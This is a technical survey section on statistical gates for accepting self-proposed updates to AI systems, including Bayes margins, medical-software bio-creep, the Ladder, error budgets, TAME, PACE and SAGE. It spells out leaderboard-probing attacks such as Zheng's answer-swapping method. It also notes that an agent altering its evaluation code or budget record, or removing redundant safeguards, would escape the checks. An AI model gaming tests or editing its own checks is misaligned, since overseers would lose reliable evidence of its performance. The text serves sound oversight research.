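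### Why a fixed 5% level matches only by coincidence

A significance test requires an improvement of at least a fixed number of standard errors, 1.645 at the 5% level. The Bayes margin in the example is equivalent to a test at about the 1% level on 100 tasks, 13% on 400 and 29% on 1,600. It matches the 5% test only at about 185 tasks. A different m, s or v would change that number, and if past changes helped on average, the two would not match at any number of tasks.

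Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020) also argue, in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, that nothing in the formula makes the 5% significance level optimal. In their example, a firm tests a change in some of its 1,000 business units. It expects the change to lose 5% of revenue on average, with a standard deviation of 5%. The best threshold is between 0.29 and 0.57 standard errors, depending on the cost of the test. When the test is cheap and includes about 890 units, replacing the 5% rule with the best threshold raises expected profit from 0.27% to 0.30% of revenue. The difference is small because a test that large leaves few doubtful cases.

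The significance levels suggested by actual decisions also vary widely. Hu and Tang chose the level that gave the greatest gain in pilot runs, and got values between 20% and 50% for sorting questions but 1% for sorting bank messages. Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2021) found the 5% level "far from optimal" for Amazon's supply chain and recommended setting the level from data. The share of accepted changes that are useless depends on the mix of candidates as well as the level. In *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, Berman and Van den Bulte (2022) found a high share in online tests, mainly because so many of the tested changes had no effect.

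### The case for a conventional test

The main argument for a significance test is that it needs no estimate of m or s, and errors in these estimates can be harmful. Suppose a team using 400 tasks believes that s is 4 points when it is really 2. Its margin falls to 2.5 tasks, and it loses a total of 1.9 points over 100 decisions. If it believes that s is 1 point, the margin rises to 40 tasks and the gate accepts almost nothing. In the same situation, the 5% test gains 2.8 points and the correct margin gains 3.9. An error of a factor of two in either direction therefore makes the Bayes gate worse than the conventional test. Hu and Tang likewise conclude that a conservative default is safer when the pilot data do not match the task.

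Azevedo, Mao and colleagues also consider minimax regret, which likewise makes no assumption about past changes but leads to keep-if-better rather than the 5% level. Minimax regret chooses the rule whose worst possible shortfall against a perfect decision is smallest, and that rule accepts any positive measured gain. Keep-if-better comes close to the best possible profit in their example, but the first table showed how much it can lose when most changes are harmful and the test is small. Choosing 5% over keep-if-better means giving extra weight to false deployments.

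The error rate of a conventional test is also easier to state to other people. *False Positive Risk in A/B Testing* describes the significance level as an objective probability, which does not depend on the mix of changes. A regulator or customer does not need to agree on m and s to check a claim that the gate accepts at most 5% of useless changes. The claim holds only if the candidate was chosen without using the test tasks.

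The people proposing changes may also have an interest in the estimates. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *False Positives and Innovation Incentives*, note that companies usually set launch thresholds for a whole platform rather than for each project. In their model, an engineer who earns a bonus for each launch may test weak features because some will pass by luck. Such a bonus would lower m, so a margin calculated before the bonus was introduced would be too lenient. A team with its own margin could also lower that margin by reporting optimistic values of m, which it could not do with a common significance level.

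A team can still publish error rates for a margin based on past changes. In the example, it could report that its 10-task margin accepts roughly 13% of useless changes on a set of 400. Outsiders can check this figure without accepting the prior, though they would have to accept the prior to agree that 13% is a better choice than 5%.

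## Proofs and simulations of many decisions in a row

Small errors can add up when each accepted candidate becomes the next incumbent. Suppose a gate has a non-inferiority margin of 1 point, so it accepts any candidate at most 1 point worse than the incumbent. After 20 acceptances, a system that began at 80% could be at 60%, although every decision followed the rule. Even a gate that tolerates no loss can make mistakes by chance. If a team tests 40 candidates that are no better or worse than the incumbent, each at the 5% level and on fresh tasks, it has an 87% chance of accepting at least one.

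### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved, a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied whether the same could happen to medical AI. The risk is greater because manufacturers can change software far more often than drugs.

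The simulation modeled a yes-or-no diagnosis and scored each version by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it was no more than 5 percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one. Two simple policies tested each update at the 5% significance level, one against the latest approved version and the other against the original.

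A stricter policy tested each update against every version approved so far, starting with the oldest and stopping at the first failure. It also limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any 15 rounds. An approval counts as bad if the update is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version, even if it is acceptable compared with the latest.

In one simulation, the proposed updates got worse over 200 rounds. Each update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measures alternated between losing and gaining. In another simulation, of 100 rounds, the updates improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of worsening and ten of improving. The table gives averages over 50 repetitions. The counts of versions include the original, and "bad approvals" is the highest average number in any 15 rounds.

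| Policy | Declining updates: versions approved | Bad approvals | Final sensitivity | Rising and falling updates: versions approved | Bad approvals | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 1.0 | 0 | 78.8% | 1.0 | 0 | 69.7% |
| Test against the latest version | 9.9 | 1.18 | 71.5% | 3.7 | 0.02 | 80.1% |
| Test against the original | 2.2 | 0.06 | 77.9% | 43.4 | 6.30 | 74.9% |
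| Test against all approved versions | 2.0 | 0 | 77.8% | 2.9 | 0 | 79.9% |

Testing against the latest version allowed bio-creep. When successive updates got worse, performance fell by about 7 points on both measures. Testing against the original prevented that decline but failed in the other simulation. Once some updates were far better than the original, later ones could be much worse than those and still beat it. Testing against all approved versions avoided both problems.

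The stricter policy was slower to accept real improvements. In a 20-round simulation where every update improved both measures by 4%, it approved 4.0 versions, compared with 4.4 for testing against the latest version and 19 for approving everything. Average sensitivity over the run was 75.3% under the stricter policy, 77.1% when testing against the latest version and 79.0% when approving everything.

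The final score may not show such delays. When the developer simply retrained a model on a growing dataset, the stricter policy's final sensitivity was less than 1 point below that of approving everything, but its average sensitivity over the 40 rounds was almost 10 points lower. In real use, patients would have had the weaker versions in the meantime.

The policy's guarantee also requires a stable patient population. In a simulation where the better of two versions changed over time, the policy ended with 63% sensitivity, while the original version would have had 77%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a policy for shifting data. It uses monitoring results to adjust how readily it approves updates, and it lets the software decline to make a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss. If the data shift gradually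 enough, the average loss stays below that fixed loss plus a small margin.

In the United States, manufacturers can agree on update rules with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a change that cannot meet the plan's acceptance criteria needs a new submission, but the guidance is not binding.

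A manufacturer therefore has to set its acceptance criteria before it builds the changes. If the plan required only that each version be nearly as good as the last, it would allow the same bio-creep as in the simulation. Comparing each version with a fixed reference, such as the version the FDA first authorized, would limit the total decline.

### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a rule to limit the overfitting that Hardt described in machine-learning competitions. The rule applies to the public leaderboard, which shows entrants' scores on the hidden test. The leaderboard shows a new best score, rounded to a multiple of a set step, only if the score beats the entrant's previous best by more than that step. Otherwise it shows the previous best again, so the entrant learns only that the submission did not improve enough.

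With a step of 5%, the displayed score can rise only about 20 times, however many submissions the entrant makes. This limits the number of possible feedback histories. For any one history, the entrant's submissions do not depend further on the test data, so an ordinary bound on sampling error applies. Blum and Hardt add up the chances of a large error over all histories.

A smaller step allows more histories and therefore more overfitting, while a larger one makes the displayed score less precise. If s is the step and n the number of test items, the overfitting error is roughly 1/√(sn), leaving out logarithms. The best compromise makes this about equal to the step itself, which gives

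s ≈ 1/∛n

When the test set grows eightfold, the step halves as a share of the set and quadruples as a count. A step of 50 items on a set of 1,000 would become 200 items on a set of 8,000. A margin for a single decision grows only with the square root of the set's size, so it would rise from 50 to about 141, while a fixed fraction would rise to 400. Reusing the same test therefore calls for a margin that grows faster than the square root of the set's size, at least under this proof. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method's error can shrink faster than one over the square root of the set's size, and they leave open which rate is the true limit.

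The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With 10,000 items and 100 submissions, the proof guarantees with 95% confidence only that the displayed best score is within about 15 points of its true value. Zheng (2015) points out in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* that ten times the precision requires a thousand times as many items.

Zheng also extends the bound to entrants with several accounts. The step must then grow with the cube root of the number of accounts, so it doubles with eight accounts. A team would have the same problem if several agents shared one test set and exchanged results but each had its own record of the best score.

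Blum and Hardt offer a version without a fixed step, since a suitable one is hard to choose in advance. It compares each submission with the current best item by item and requires a gain of more than one standard error of the difference. If the two systems' results differ on 20% of tasks, this means at least 5 net wins on 100 tasks and 18 on 1,600, so the required number grows with the square root of the number of tasks. A single candidate that is no better than the current best has about a 15% chance of passing. They call this test "primarily heuristic" because it does not correct for repeated use.

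Blum and Hardt tested the step-free Ladder with an attack that needs no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. In Zheng's version, with 1,000 test items, this raised the score on an ordinary leaderboard from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions. Blum and Hardt used 4,000 items and found only a small bias on the step-free Ladder.

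Zheng found another attack that does defeat the step-free version. The attacker submits half ones and half zeros, then swaps a single one and a single zero in each new submission. If both changed answers become correct, the gain is 2 items. The two submissions differ on only those 2 items, so one standard error is about 1.4 items and the gain passes. Many such edits can pass in a row, each revealing correct answers. A fixed step of, say, 10 items would block them all.

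When Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to recalculate the leaderboard for 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, only a few of the top ten places changed. The entrants had hardly overfitted the test, so the result is evidence that the rule does little harm to honest entrants, but not that it helps.

### A shared error budget

The Ladder keeps the best displayed score accurate, but it does not guarantee that every accepted change is a real improvement. Wu and colleagues aim for that guarantee. They start from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are rarely possible for systems that learn from data, so a Statistical Gödel Machine requires a statistical test instead.

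The team chooses a total chance of error for the whole run, such as 5%, and divides it among the tests. One schedule gives test k an allowance of 5%/[k(k + 1)]. The first three tests get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the total never exceeds 5%, however long the run. If the team knows there will be 40 tests, it can give each 0.125%.

In the proof, the chance of accepting a candidate that is not an improvement is at most the allowance for each test. The chance of at least one such error in the run is at most the sum of the allowances, which is at most 5%. So with at least 95% probability, every accepted change is a true improvement and the system's true score never falls.

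Each test must keep its stated error rate given everything that has happened before. The simplest way to ensure this is to freeze the candidate and then draw fresh test tasks. The tests do not have to be independent, and the agent can use earlier results to design its next candidate. The team must also count failed and interrupted tests against the budget and prevent the agent from altering the evaluation code or the record of how much budget it has used.

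Allowing a smaller chance of error on each test requires a larger margin. The next table compares the margins for a 5% level on each test with those for a 5% total divided equally among 40 tests, again assuming 20% discordance.

| | Net wins required on 400 tasks | Gain of 3 points accepted | Net wins required on 1,600 tasks | Gain of 3 points accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for each test | 16 | 35% | 30 | 85% |
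| 5% shared by 40 tests | 28 | 4% | 55 | 36% |

The shared budget nearly doubles the required count. With 400 tasks, it rejects almost every true gain of 3 points, and with 1,600 it still rejects most. Using 1,600 fresh tasks for each of 40 decisions would take 64,000 tasks.

Wu and colleagues tested the approach on a program that calculates 36 integrals. The program has seven precision settings, and its score is the share of integrals it calculates with an error below a fixed tolerance. A run starts at the third setting and has 40 rounds, each with a proposed move of one or two settings up or down. All the true scores are known, so it is clear which changes are improvements.

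The simplest gate, screening alone, accepted any candidate that did better on eight randomly drawn tasks. Two others followed this screening with a test on up to 1,024 further draws, one using a 5% level each time and the other a shared 5% budget. The results for 2,000 runs at a tolerance of 0.001 were:

| Gate | Runs with a false deployment | Final score | Task comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
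| Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a shared 5% budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

With screening alone, every run that had a false deployment included at least one harmful change, not just useless ones. Still, the final score was less than 2 points lower than with the stricter gates, which needed eight to nine times as many comparisons. At a tolerance of 0.0001, screening alone produced no false deployments in 2,000 runs and reached a final score of 61.0%, the same as the two gates with a further test, so the extra tests brought no benefit at that tolerance.

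Neither the shared budget nor separate 5% tests made an error here. In a second set of simulations, which mixed helpful, useless and harmful candidates, the shared budget made fewer errors. In four settings, between 0.15% and 0.20% of runs had a false deployment with the shared budget, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% with separate tests. But nearly all the errors it prevented were deployments of useless changes. Even with separate tests, at most one run in 2,000 had a harmful deployment.

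The budget also used more comparisons and missed more improvements than separate tests. In one setting, it accepted an average of 5.03 improvements per run instead of 5.36, and used 7,135 comparisons instead of 5,960. Its final score was lower in all four settings. By the tenth test, the chance of accepting one of the smaller improvements had fallen from 28.7% to 4.6%. A better test could reverse only part of this drop, because no test with the same allowance and at most 512 observations could raise the chance above 14.6%.

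A budget that never renews can eventually stop progress. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of evidence from any one test is limited, the expected number of acceptances over an endless run is finite. Feng and colleagues' stricter policy avoids this by counting only the last 15 rounds, but it then no longer limits errors over the whole life of the software. Feng and colleagues suggest using an automatic policy between full expert reviews every couple of years.

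### Limits on losses within the average

A system's average score can rise steadily while it gets much worse at one kind of task. The Two-Gate rule in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits this by requiring a minimum gain on tasks the incumbent fails and capping the average change, in either direction, on tasks the incumbent solves.

Suppose the incumbent solves 60% of tasks and the cap is 5%. A candidate could then lose up to 3 points overall on the solved tasks, so it must gain more than 3 points on the failed tasks, plus an allowance for sampling error. If the tests are valid at every step, the guaranteed gains add up over the run. When the incumbent's score is high, however, too few failed tasks remain to offset the possible loss. If tasks are simply right or wrong, no candidate can pass a 5% cap once the incumbent scores above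 about 95.2%, which is also the ceiling for a 5% ratio margin. Cai and colleagues raise this ceiling with a variant that measures each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the largest loss the cap allows.

The cap applies to an average over all solved tasks and compares only with the current agent, so scores in one category of tasks can still decline step by step. *TAME* addresses this with a gate that requires the average gain to reach a margin and the score in every category to stay within a set tolerance of a reference score. The reference can be the current system's score, the starting system's score, or the best score of any accepted version in that category.

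A worked example with two categories shows the effect of this choice. The margin on the average is 0.5 points, and the tolerance in each category is 2 points. The example assumes exact scores to leave out luck. The system starts at 50% in category A and 10% in category B, and six harmless changes raise A to 80%. Each of the next 25 candidates lowers A by 1.9 points and raises B by 3.5, so the average rises by 0.8.

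| Reference for each category | Number of the 25 candidates accepted | Final score in A | Final score in B | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 25 | 32.5% | 97.5% | 65.0% |
| Starting system | 16 | 49.6% | 66.0% | 57.8% |
| Best level reached | 1 | 78.1% | 13.5% | 45.8% |

When the incumbent is the reference, each loss is within the tolerance, but together the losses take category A 47.5 points below its peak. Using the starting system's score as the reference stops the decline near 50%, and using the best score reached so far stops it near 80%. The gate that protects A least also has the highest average. It gives the best result if a point in B is worth as much as a point in A, but not if A is a safety requirement, such as refusing dangerous requests, because then no gain in B makes up for the loss.

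*TAME* proves two results that hold over a whole run. First, if the margin is larger than the possible error in the measured gain, every accepted change raises the true average. Second, with either fixed reference (the starting level or the best level reached), no category falls below that level by more than the tolerance plus twice the possible error in a category's score. Using the incumbent's score as the reference gives no comparable limit over a run.

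A margin large enough for the proof can stop progress altogether. In simulations with six categories and 300 decisions per run, the proof required a margin of 19 points when each category had 100 fresh items, and the gates accepted only one change across 18,000 runs. With larger sets, up to 20,000 items per category, they accepted more than 600,000 changes, and none lowered the true average. Halving the margin still produced no such errors, so it was much larger than necessary. With moderate conflict between categories, a gate that used the starting level as its reference achieved 42% of the possible gain with 1,200 items per category and 86% with 20,000.

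The simulations also included smaller margins that lack this guarantee. The next table shows results for gates without a category check, tested with 100 fresh items per category and a strong conflict between categories. The middle column gives the range over three simulated problems, and the last column gives the average.

| Margin, in standard errors of the measured gain | Runs in which the true average fell by more than 2 points at some stage | Gain over 300 decisions |
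|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96–100% | 27 points |
| 0.5 | 81–99% | 29 points |
| 1 | 35–74% | 28 points |
| 2 | 2–5% | 19 points |
| 3 | under 1% | 8 points |

A margin of one standard error did not reduce final performance, but a margin of two reduced the gain by almost a third. The size of this loss depends on the quality of the candidates. When the proposer built each candidate from ten rounds of drafting and screening, a margin of two standard errors reduced the gain by at most 4 points, because most candidates were good enough to exceed it easily.

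Requiring a margin of improvement in the average score did not prevent large drops in individual categories. In the next table, a category counts as lost if its score was more than 20 points below its starting score at any stage. All the gates except keep-if-better used a margin of two standard errors, and the tolerance for each category was 5 points.

| Gate | Runs that lost a category | Gain over 300 decisions |
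|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 40–98% | 29 points |
| Margin only | 25–82% | 19 points |
| Margin and check against the incumbent | 20–58% | 17 points |
| Margin and check against the starting system | at most 1% | 13 points |
| Margin and check against the best level reached | under 1% | 9 points |

Under the incumbent check, 5% to 15% of runs had lost a category after 100 decisions, and 20% to 58% had after 300. Setting the tolerance to zero prevented nearly all of these losses but also blocked most improvements. Checking against the starting system with a tolerance of 5 points protected the categories about as well and allowed larger gains.

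These figures come from problems with a strong conflict between categories. When improving one category never harmed another, the fixed references had no downside, but there was also no harm for them to prevent.

### Prompt edits by a language model

*TAME* also reports runs in which a small language model, Qwen3-4B, rewrote its own prompt for six kinds of arithmetic and geometry problems. The problems were a deliberately difficult case, because 66 of 100 proposed edits raised the average score but lowered at least one category's score by more than 5 points. Each run had 50 decisions and started from an average score of 39%.

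Without a category check, the system had a large loss in some category at some stage in 13 of 30 runs. This happened in none of 30 runs when the check compared each category with its starting level or the best level it had reached. In one run, the first accepted edit raised the average from 39% to 61% while geometry fell from 29% to 8%. Later edits repaired the large losses in all 13 runs, so testing only the final prompt would have missed them, although they would have affected users of the earlier versions.

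The category checks reduced the gain from 44 points with keep-if-better to 37 with the starting-level check and 34 with the best-level check. The incumbent check also prevented large losses in all 15 of its runs. But each run had only about four accepted edits, too few for small losses to build up as they did in the simulations.

A separate experiment tested the margin alone, starting from a strong prompt that scored 78%. Each run had 100 decisions, and each decision used 50 fresh items per category.

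| Margin | Runs in which the average fell by more than 2 points | Accepted edits that brought no gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 10 | 54 of 120 | 3.7 points |
| 1 standard error | 0 of 10 | 9 of 39 | 3.4 points |
| 2 standard errors | 0 of 10 | 4 of 12 | 1.3 points |

In the language-model runs, a margin of one standard error kept almost all of the gain, as in the simulations. It also prevented every fall of more than 2 points, whereas 35–74% of the simulated runs with that margin still had one. A margin of two standard errors lost about two thirds of the gain, compared with almost a third in the simulations. The language-model figures come from only ten runs per margin with one small model.

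### Test items the proposer has not seen

All these guarantees require that the test items not influence the candidate, except through feedback that the proof accounts for. In one of *TAME*'s simulations, the proposer could see the test set and write edits that fixed particular items without improving the system. A gate that checked every category against its starting score lost a category in 68% of runs when the test set was visible, and in none when the same set was hidden. The check failed on the visible set because memorized answers masked the true decline.

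Drawing fresh items for every decision meets this condition, but it requires many items. A team can instead reuse a hidden set and tell the proposer only whether the gate accepted its candidate. *TAME*'s proof for this case counts possible histories of decisions, as Blum and Hardt's does. The proof requires the team to replace the set after a limited number of acceptances, because a history with few acceptances reveals little about the items.

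For 300 decisions, six categories and at most ten acceptances, *TAME*'s formula requires a reused set only about 5.8 times as large as a fresh set for a single decision, whereas using a fresh set for every decision would take 300 times as many items as that single set. The reused set would still need about 13,800 items per category to keep the error in every category's score below 5 points.

Hiding the items from the model does not remove the winner's curse when the set is small. Another experiment with Qwen3-4B used keep-if-better for 100 decisions on a set with 10 items per category. The measured gain was 6.8 points too high when the model was shown failures from that set, and still 4.6 points too high when it was not. With 40 items per category, the measured gain was about 1 point too high in both cases.

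The guarantees also cover only what the test measures. *TAME* gives the example of a system with several safeguards against the same failure. Removing one changes no score, so every gate described here would classify the edit as harmless. A series of such edits could remove all but one safeguard before any test detected a loss.

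## Experiments on which edits language-model agents accept

Simulations depend on assumptions about the candidate changes. Several research teams have instead let language-model agents propose real edits to their own instructions and code, and examined which edits a gate accepted.

### Keep-if-better on 40 reused tasks

ZayxShawn tested gates on small Qwen2.5 language models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) that solve school mathematics problems. Only the instructions in the prompt changed. Another language model proposed one edit per round, and the gate judged every edit on the same 40 problems. ZayxShawn audited each accepted edit on 120 problems that no gate used. An accepted edit counted as false if its audited gain was zero or less, and as harmful if it was below zero.

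ZayxShawn built one known improvement into the first experiment by putting a damaging instruction in the starting prompt. Removing it would raise the score by more than 50 points. The table gives averages over five runs. The fixed-size test compares wins and losses once, after a preset number of problems. PACE, ZayxShawn's gate, checks the evidence as results come in.

| Model size | Gate | Edits accepted per run | False | Harmful | Audited gain |
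|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Keep-if-better | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 points |
| 1.5 billion | Fixed-size test | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 points |
| 1.5 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 points |
| 3 billion | Keep-if-better | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 points |
| 3 billion | Fixed-size test | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 points |
| 3 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 points |

Both statistical gates accepted the planted improvement and nothing else. The fixed-size test did as well as PACE, so the only advantage of checking continuously was that PACE could stop early, scoring about 18% fewer problems than keep-if-better. With the smaller model, the extra edits that keep-if-better accepted made no difference to the final score. With the larger one, keep-if-better gained 20 points less on average, but its gain varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 30 points) that five runs can't establish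 a difference.

This was an easy test for any gate with a margin. A gain of 57 percentage points is about 23 net wins on 40 problems, so a count margin of 5 or 10 would have accepted it too. PACE accepted only ten edits across the two model sizes. None of them was false, but with a sample that small, the true share of accepted edits that are false could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

ZayxShawn also ran a milder version with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, in which removing the bad instruction added only about 18 points. PACE again accepted no false edits but gained 14 points on average. Keep-if-better gained the full 18, but 17% of the edits it accepted were harmful.

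### When there is nothing to find

In the second experiment, ZayxShawn planted no improvement. The models' output was partly random, so scores fluctuated, and keep-if-better counted many of these fluctuations as improvements. The table gives averages over three runs, with the standard deviation between runs in the last column.

| Model size | Edits accepted per run | False | Change in audited score |
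|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 ± 3.0 points |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 ± 7.0 points |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 points |

The statistical gates accepted fewer than one edit per run on average. Over all nine runs, the reported averages work out to three edits for the fixed-size test and two for PACE, and the audit labelled all five false. A third gate, designed to control the share of false acceptances over the whole run, accepted no edits in this experiment. But in the first experiment it never accepted the planted improvement at its strictest setting, so ZayxShawn dropped it.

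Keep-if-better clearly accepted many bad edits, but the damage was modest. The drop in score is reasonably clear only for the smallest model. For the largest, the audit labelled about 40 accepted edits false, yet the score did not change. Since none of these edits raised the audited score, nearly all of them must have had no effect on it. A team would still have deployed 13 new versions per run for no benefit.

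The audit is also too small to classify single edits reliably. If an edit changes the result on 20% of problems but has no true net effect, an audit of 120 problems shows a gain, and so counts the edit as a success, 46% of the time. An edit with a true gain of 2 points would count as false about 35% of the time. The percentages in both tables are therefore rough, although the difference between about 15 accepted edits and almost none is far too large to be an audit error.

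ZayxShawn found the same pattern on a second set of arithmetic problems and on multiple-choice science questions. When no improvement was planted, keep-if-better accepted 12 to 16 edits per run, of which 67% to 93% were false, and PACE accepted essentially none. All the models came from one family, and the agents only answered questions.

### The betting test, step by step

PACE treats each task as a bet on the candidate. With ZayxShawn's settings, it works as follows:

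1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the same task. If both succeed or both fail, the wealth stays the same.
3. If only the candidate succeeds, multiply the wealth by 1.5. If only the incumbent succeeds, multiply it by 0.5.
4. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, reject it.

The threshold of 20 comes from the tolerated error rate of 5%, since 1/0.05 = 20. For a useless candidate, wins and losses are equally likely, so each bet multiplies the wealth by (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1 on average. Ville's inequality, a standard result, then implies that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. Unlike the error rate of an ordinary significance test, this limit holds however often the team checks the results.

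Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so eight are enough. A candidate with one loss needs 10 wins, and one with two losses needs 11. In general, the number of wins has to reach

7.4 + 1.71 × losses

because it takes 1.71 wins to make up for each halving. PACE is therefore close to a count margin of about 7 tasks combined with a penalty for every task the candidate breaks.

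On 40 tasks this gate is very strict. The candidate needs at least 8 net wins, or 20% of the set, at the moment of acceptance. If 20% of tasks are discordant, only about 8 of the 40 produce a bet. A candidate with no true gain then passes about 0.3% of the time, far below the permitted 5%. But a candidate with a true gain of 3 points passes only about 1% of the time, and one with a true gain of 8 points only about 5%.

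In the second experiment, PACE accepted almost nothing when there was no large improvement to find, but these figures imply that it would also have accepted almost nothing if many of the edits had been worth 5 points each. The experiment shows that PACE resists noise. Of ZayxShawn's tests, only the milder version of the first experiment begins to show how often PACE misses real gains. ZayxShawn accepts this limit and advises against using PACE where true gains are likely to be tiny and missing one does more harm than a false acceptance.

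### The margin hidden in the size of the bet

More tasks would help, but only for candidates above a certain size of gain. Let p be the share of discordant tasks that the candidate wins. The logarithm of the wealth rises by ln 1.5 with each win and falls by ln 2 with each loss, so in the long run the wealth grows only if

p ln 1.5 − (1 − p) ln 2 > 0

which means that p must be above ln 2/ln 3, or about 63%. A candidate that wins exactly 63.1% of discordant tasks and loses 36.9% has net wins on 26.2% of them. With 20% discordance, that is a true gain of 5.2 points.

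A candidate below this level can still pass through early luck, but extra tasks barely raise its chance. A candidate with a true gain of 3 points wins 57.5% of discordant tasks and has at most a 28% chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20, even with unlimited test data. An exact test on a large enough set would accept the same candidate almost every time. The betting test thus has the same weakness as a fixed 5% margin, although its settings include no such margin.

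The hidden margin changes with the discordance rate, unlike a true fraction margin. At 5% discordance it is 1.3 points, so PACE accepts smaller gains from small edits that change few results. The margin also depends on the size of the bet. Betting a tenth of the wealth instead of half lowers the required win share to 52.5%, or a gain of about 1 point at 20% discordance. The candidate would then need 32 straight wins instead of 8, so a small bet only suits a large set of tasks. ZayxShawn varied the error rate from 1% to 10% and the number of tasks from 20 to 80, and PACE found the planted 57-point improvement every time with no false acceptances. However, that improvement is too large for these settings to matter much, and the tests did not vary the bet.

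The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, whereas an error budget covers the whole run. ZayxShawn treats the effect of reusing the 40 problems as a question to test by experiment. *TAME* therefore groups PACE with SAGE as tests on reused data that give a guarantee for each decision but not for the whole run.

### SAGE's exact test and penalty for broken tasks

SAGE also counts wins and losses task by task, but only after the whole validation set is done. Wang and colleagues designed it to replace the gate in SkillOpt, a program that improves an agent's written skill document. The original gate, described in *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), is keep-if-better. A finished document contains only one to four accepted edits, so a single bad acceptance can do a lot of damage.

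SAGE caps the share of solved tasks that an edit may break, and it also multiplies each loss by a penalty λ of at least 1. Its exact test checks whether the candidate wins reliably more than the break-even share of discordant tasks, λ/(1 + λ).

With no extra penalty (λ = 1), the break-even share is one half and the test is the exact McNemar test. Its p-value is the chance that fair coin tosses would give at least as many wins as the candidate got. For 5 wins and 3 losses, 93 of the 256 possible sequences of eight tosses have at least 5 wins, so p = 0.363. For 8 wins and no losses, only one sequence has 8 wins, so p = 0.004. At the 5% level, SAGE rejects the first edit and accepts the second, while keep-if-better accepts both.

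Software for this test must count outcomes with at least as many wins as observed. If it counts only outcomes with more wins, the first p-value falls to 0.145 and the second to zero. An edit that changes no results would get a p-value of zero instead of 1.

The next table compares the number of wins each test requires. The penalty of 2 is an example. The PACE figure is the number of wins a candidate needs for its wealth to first reach 20 after the given number of discordant tasks.

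| Discordant tasks | Exact test at 5%, no penalty | Exact test at 5%, penalty of 2 | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 16 | 12 | 15 | 13 |
| 40 | 26 | 32 | 28 |
| 100 | 59 | 75 | 66 |

As the number of discordant tasks grows, the share of them that an edit must fix to be accepted approaches one half under the unpenalized test, so that test can eventually accept any true gain. The share approaches two thirds under the penalized test and 63% under PACE, so both keep rejecting some real improvements however much data the team collects. This is a side effect of the bet in PACE, but it is deliberate in the penalized test, where a penalty of 2 treats a broken task as twice as bad as a fixed one is good.

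### What happened when SAGE replaced keep-if-better

Wang and colleagues ran SkillOpt with each gate on five benchmarks and four language models, keeping the number of proposed edits and tokens used the same. The regression rate is the share of tasks solved with the current skill document that fail after an accepted edit. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Benchmark | Regression rate, keep-if-better | Regression rate, SAGE | SAGE's advantage in final score |
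|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath (advanced mathematics) | 27.5–39.4% | 0% | 13.6–16.8 points |
| OfficeQA (questions about office documents) | 38.7–45.6% | 0% | 10.3–16.9 points |
| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheet tasks) | 13.5–20.2% | 0% | 1.7–3.7 points |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 2.5–9.6% | 0–5.1% | 1.6–11.5 points |
| SearchQA (general questions) | 2.4–5.9% | 1.3–3.7% | 2.4–8.4 points |

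SAGE lowered the regression rate in 19 of the 20 combinations and tied in the other. Its final score was higher in all 20, by an average of 8.7 points. A gate that rejects every edit would have a regression rate of zero, so a zero rate alone isn't evidence of a good gate, but the higher final scores suggest that SAGE still let useful edits through.

Wang and colleagues argue that SAGE helps most where keep-if-better breaks the most tasks. LiveMath and OfficeQA fit this explanation, but the other benchmarks fit less well. On SpreadsheetBench, SAGE eliminated a substantial regression rate but gained little, while on SearchQA it gained more even though there were almost no regressions to prevent.

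Without the exact test, SAGE still achieved 6.2 of the 8.7 points. This version differed from keep-if-better only in the penalty and the cap on broken tasks, so most of the benefit came from protecting tasks that already worked. The exact test added the other 2.5 points.

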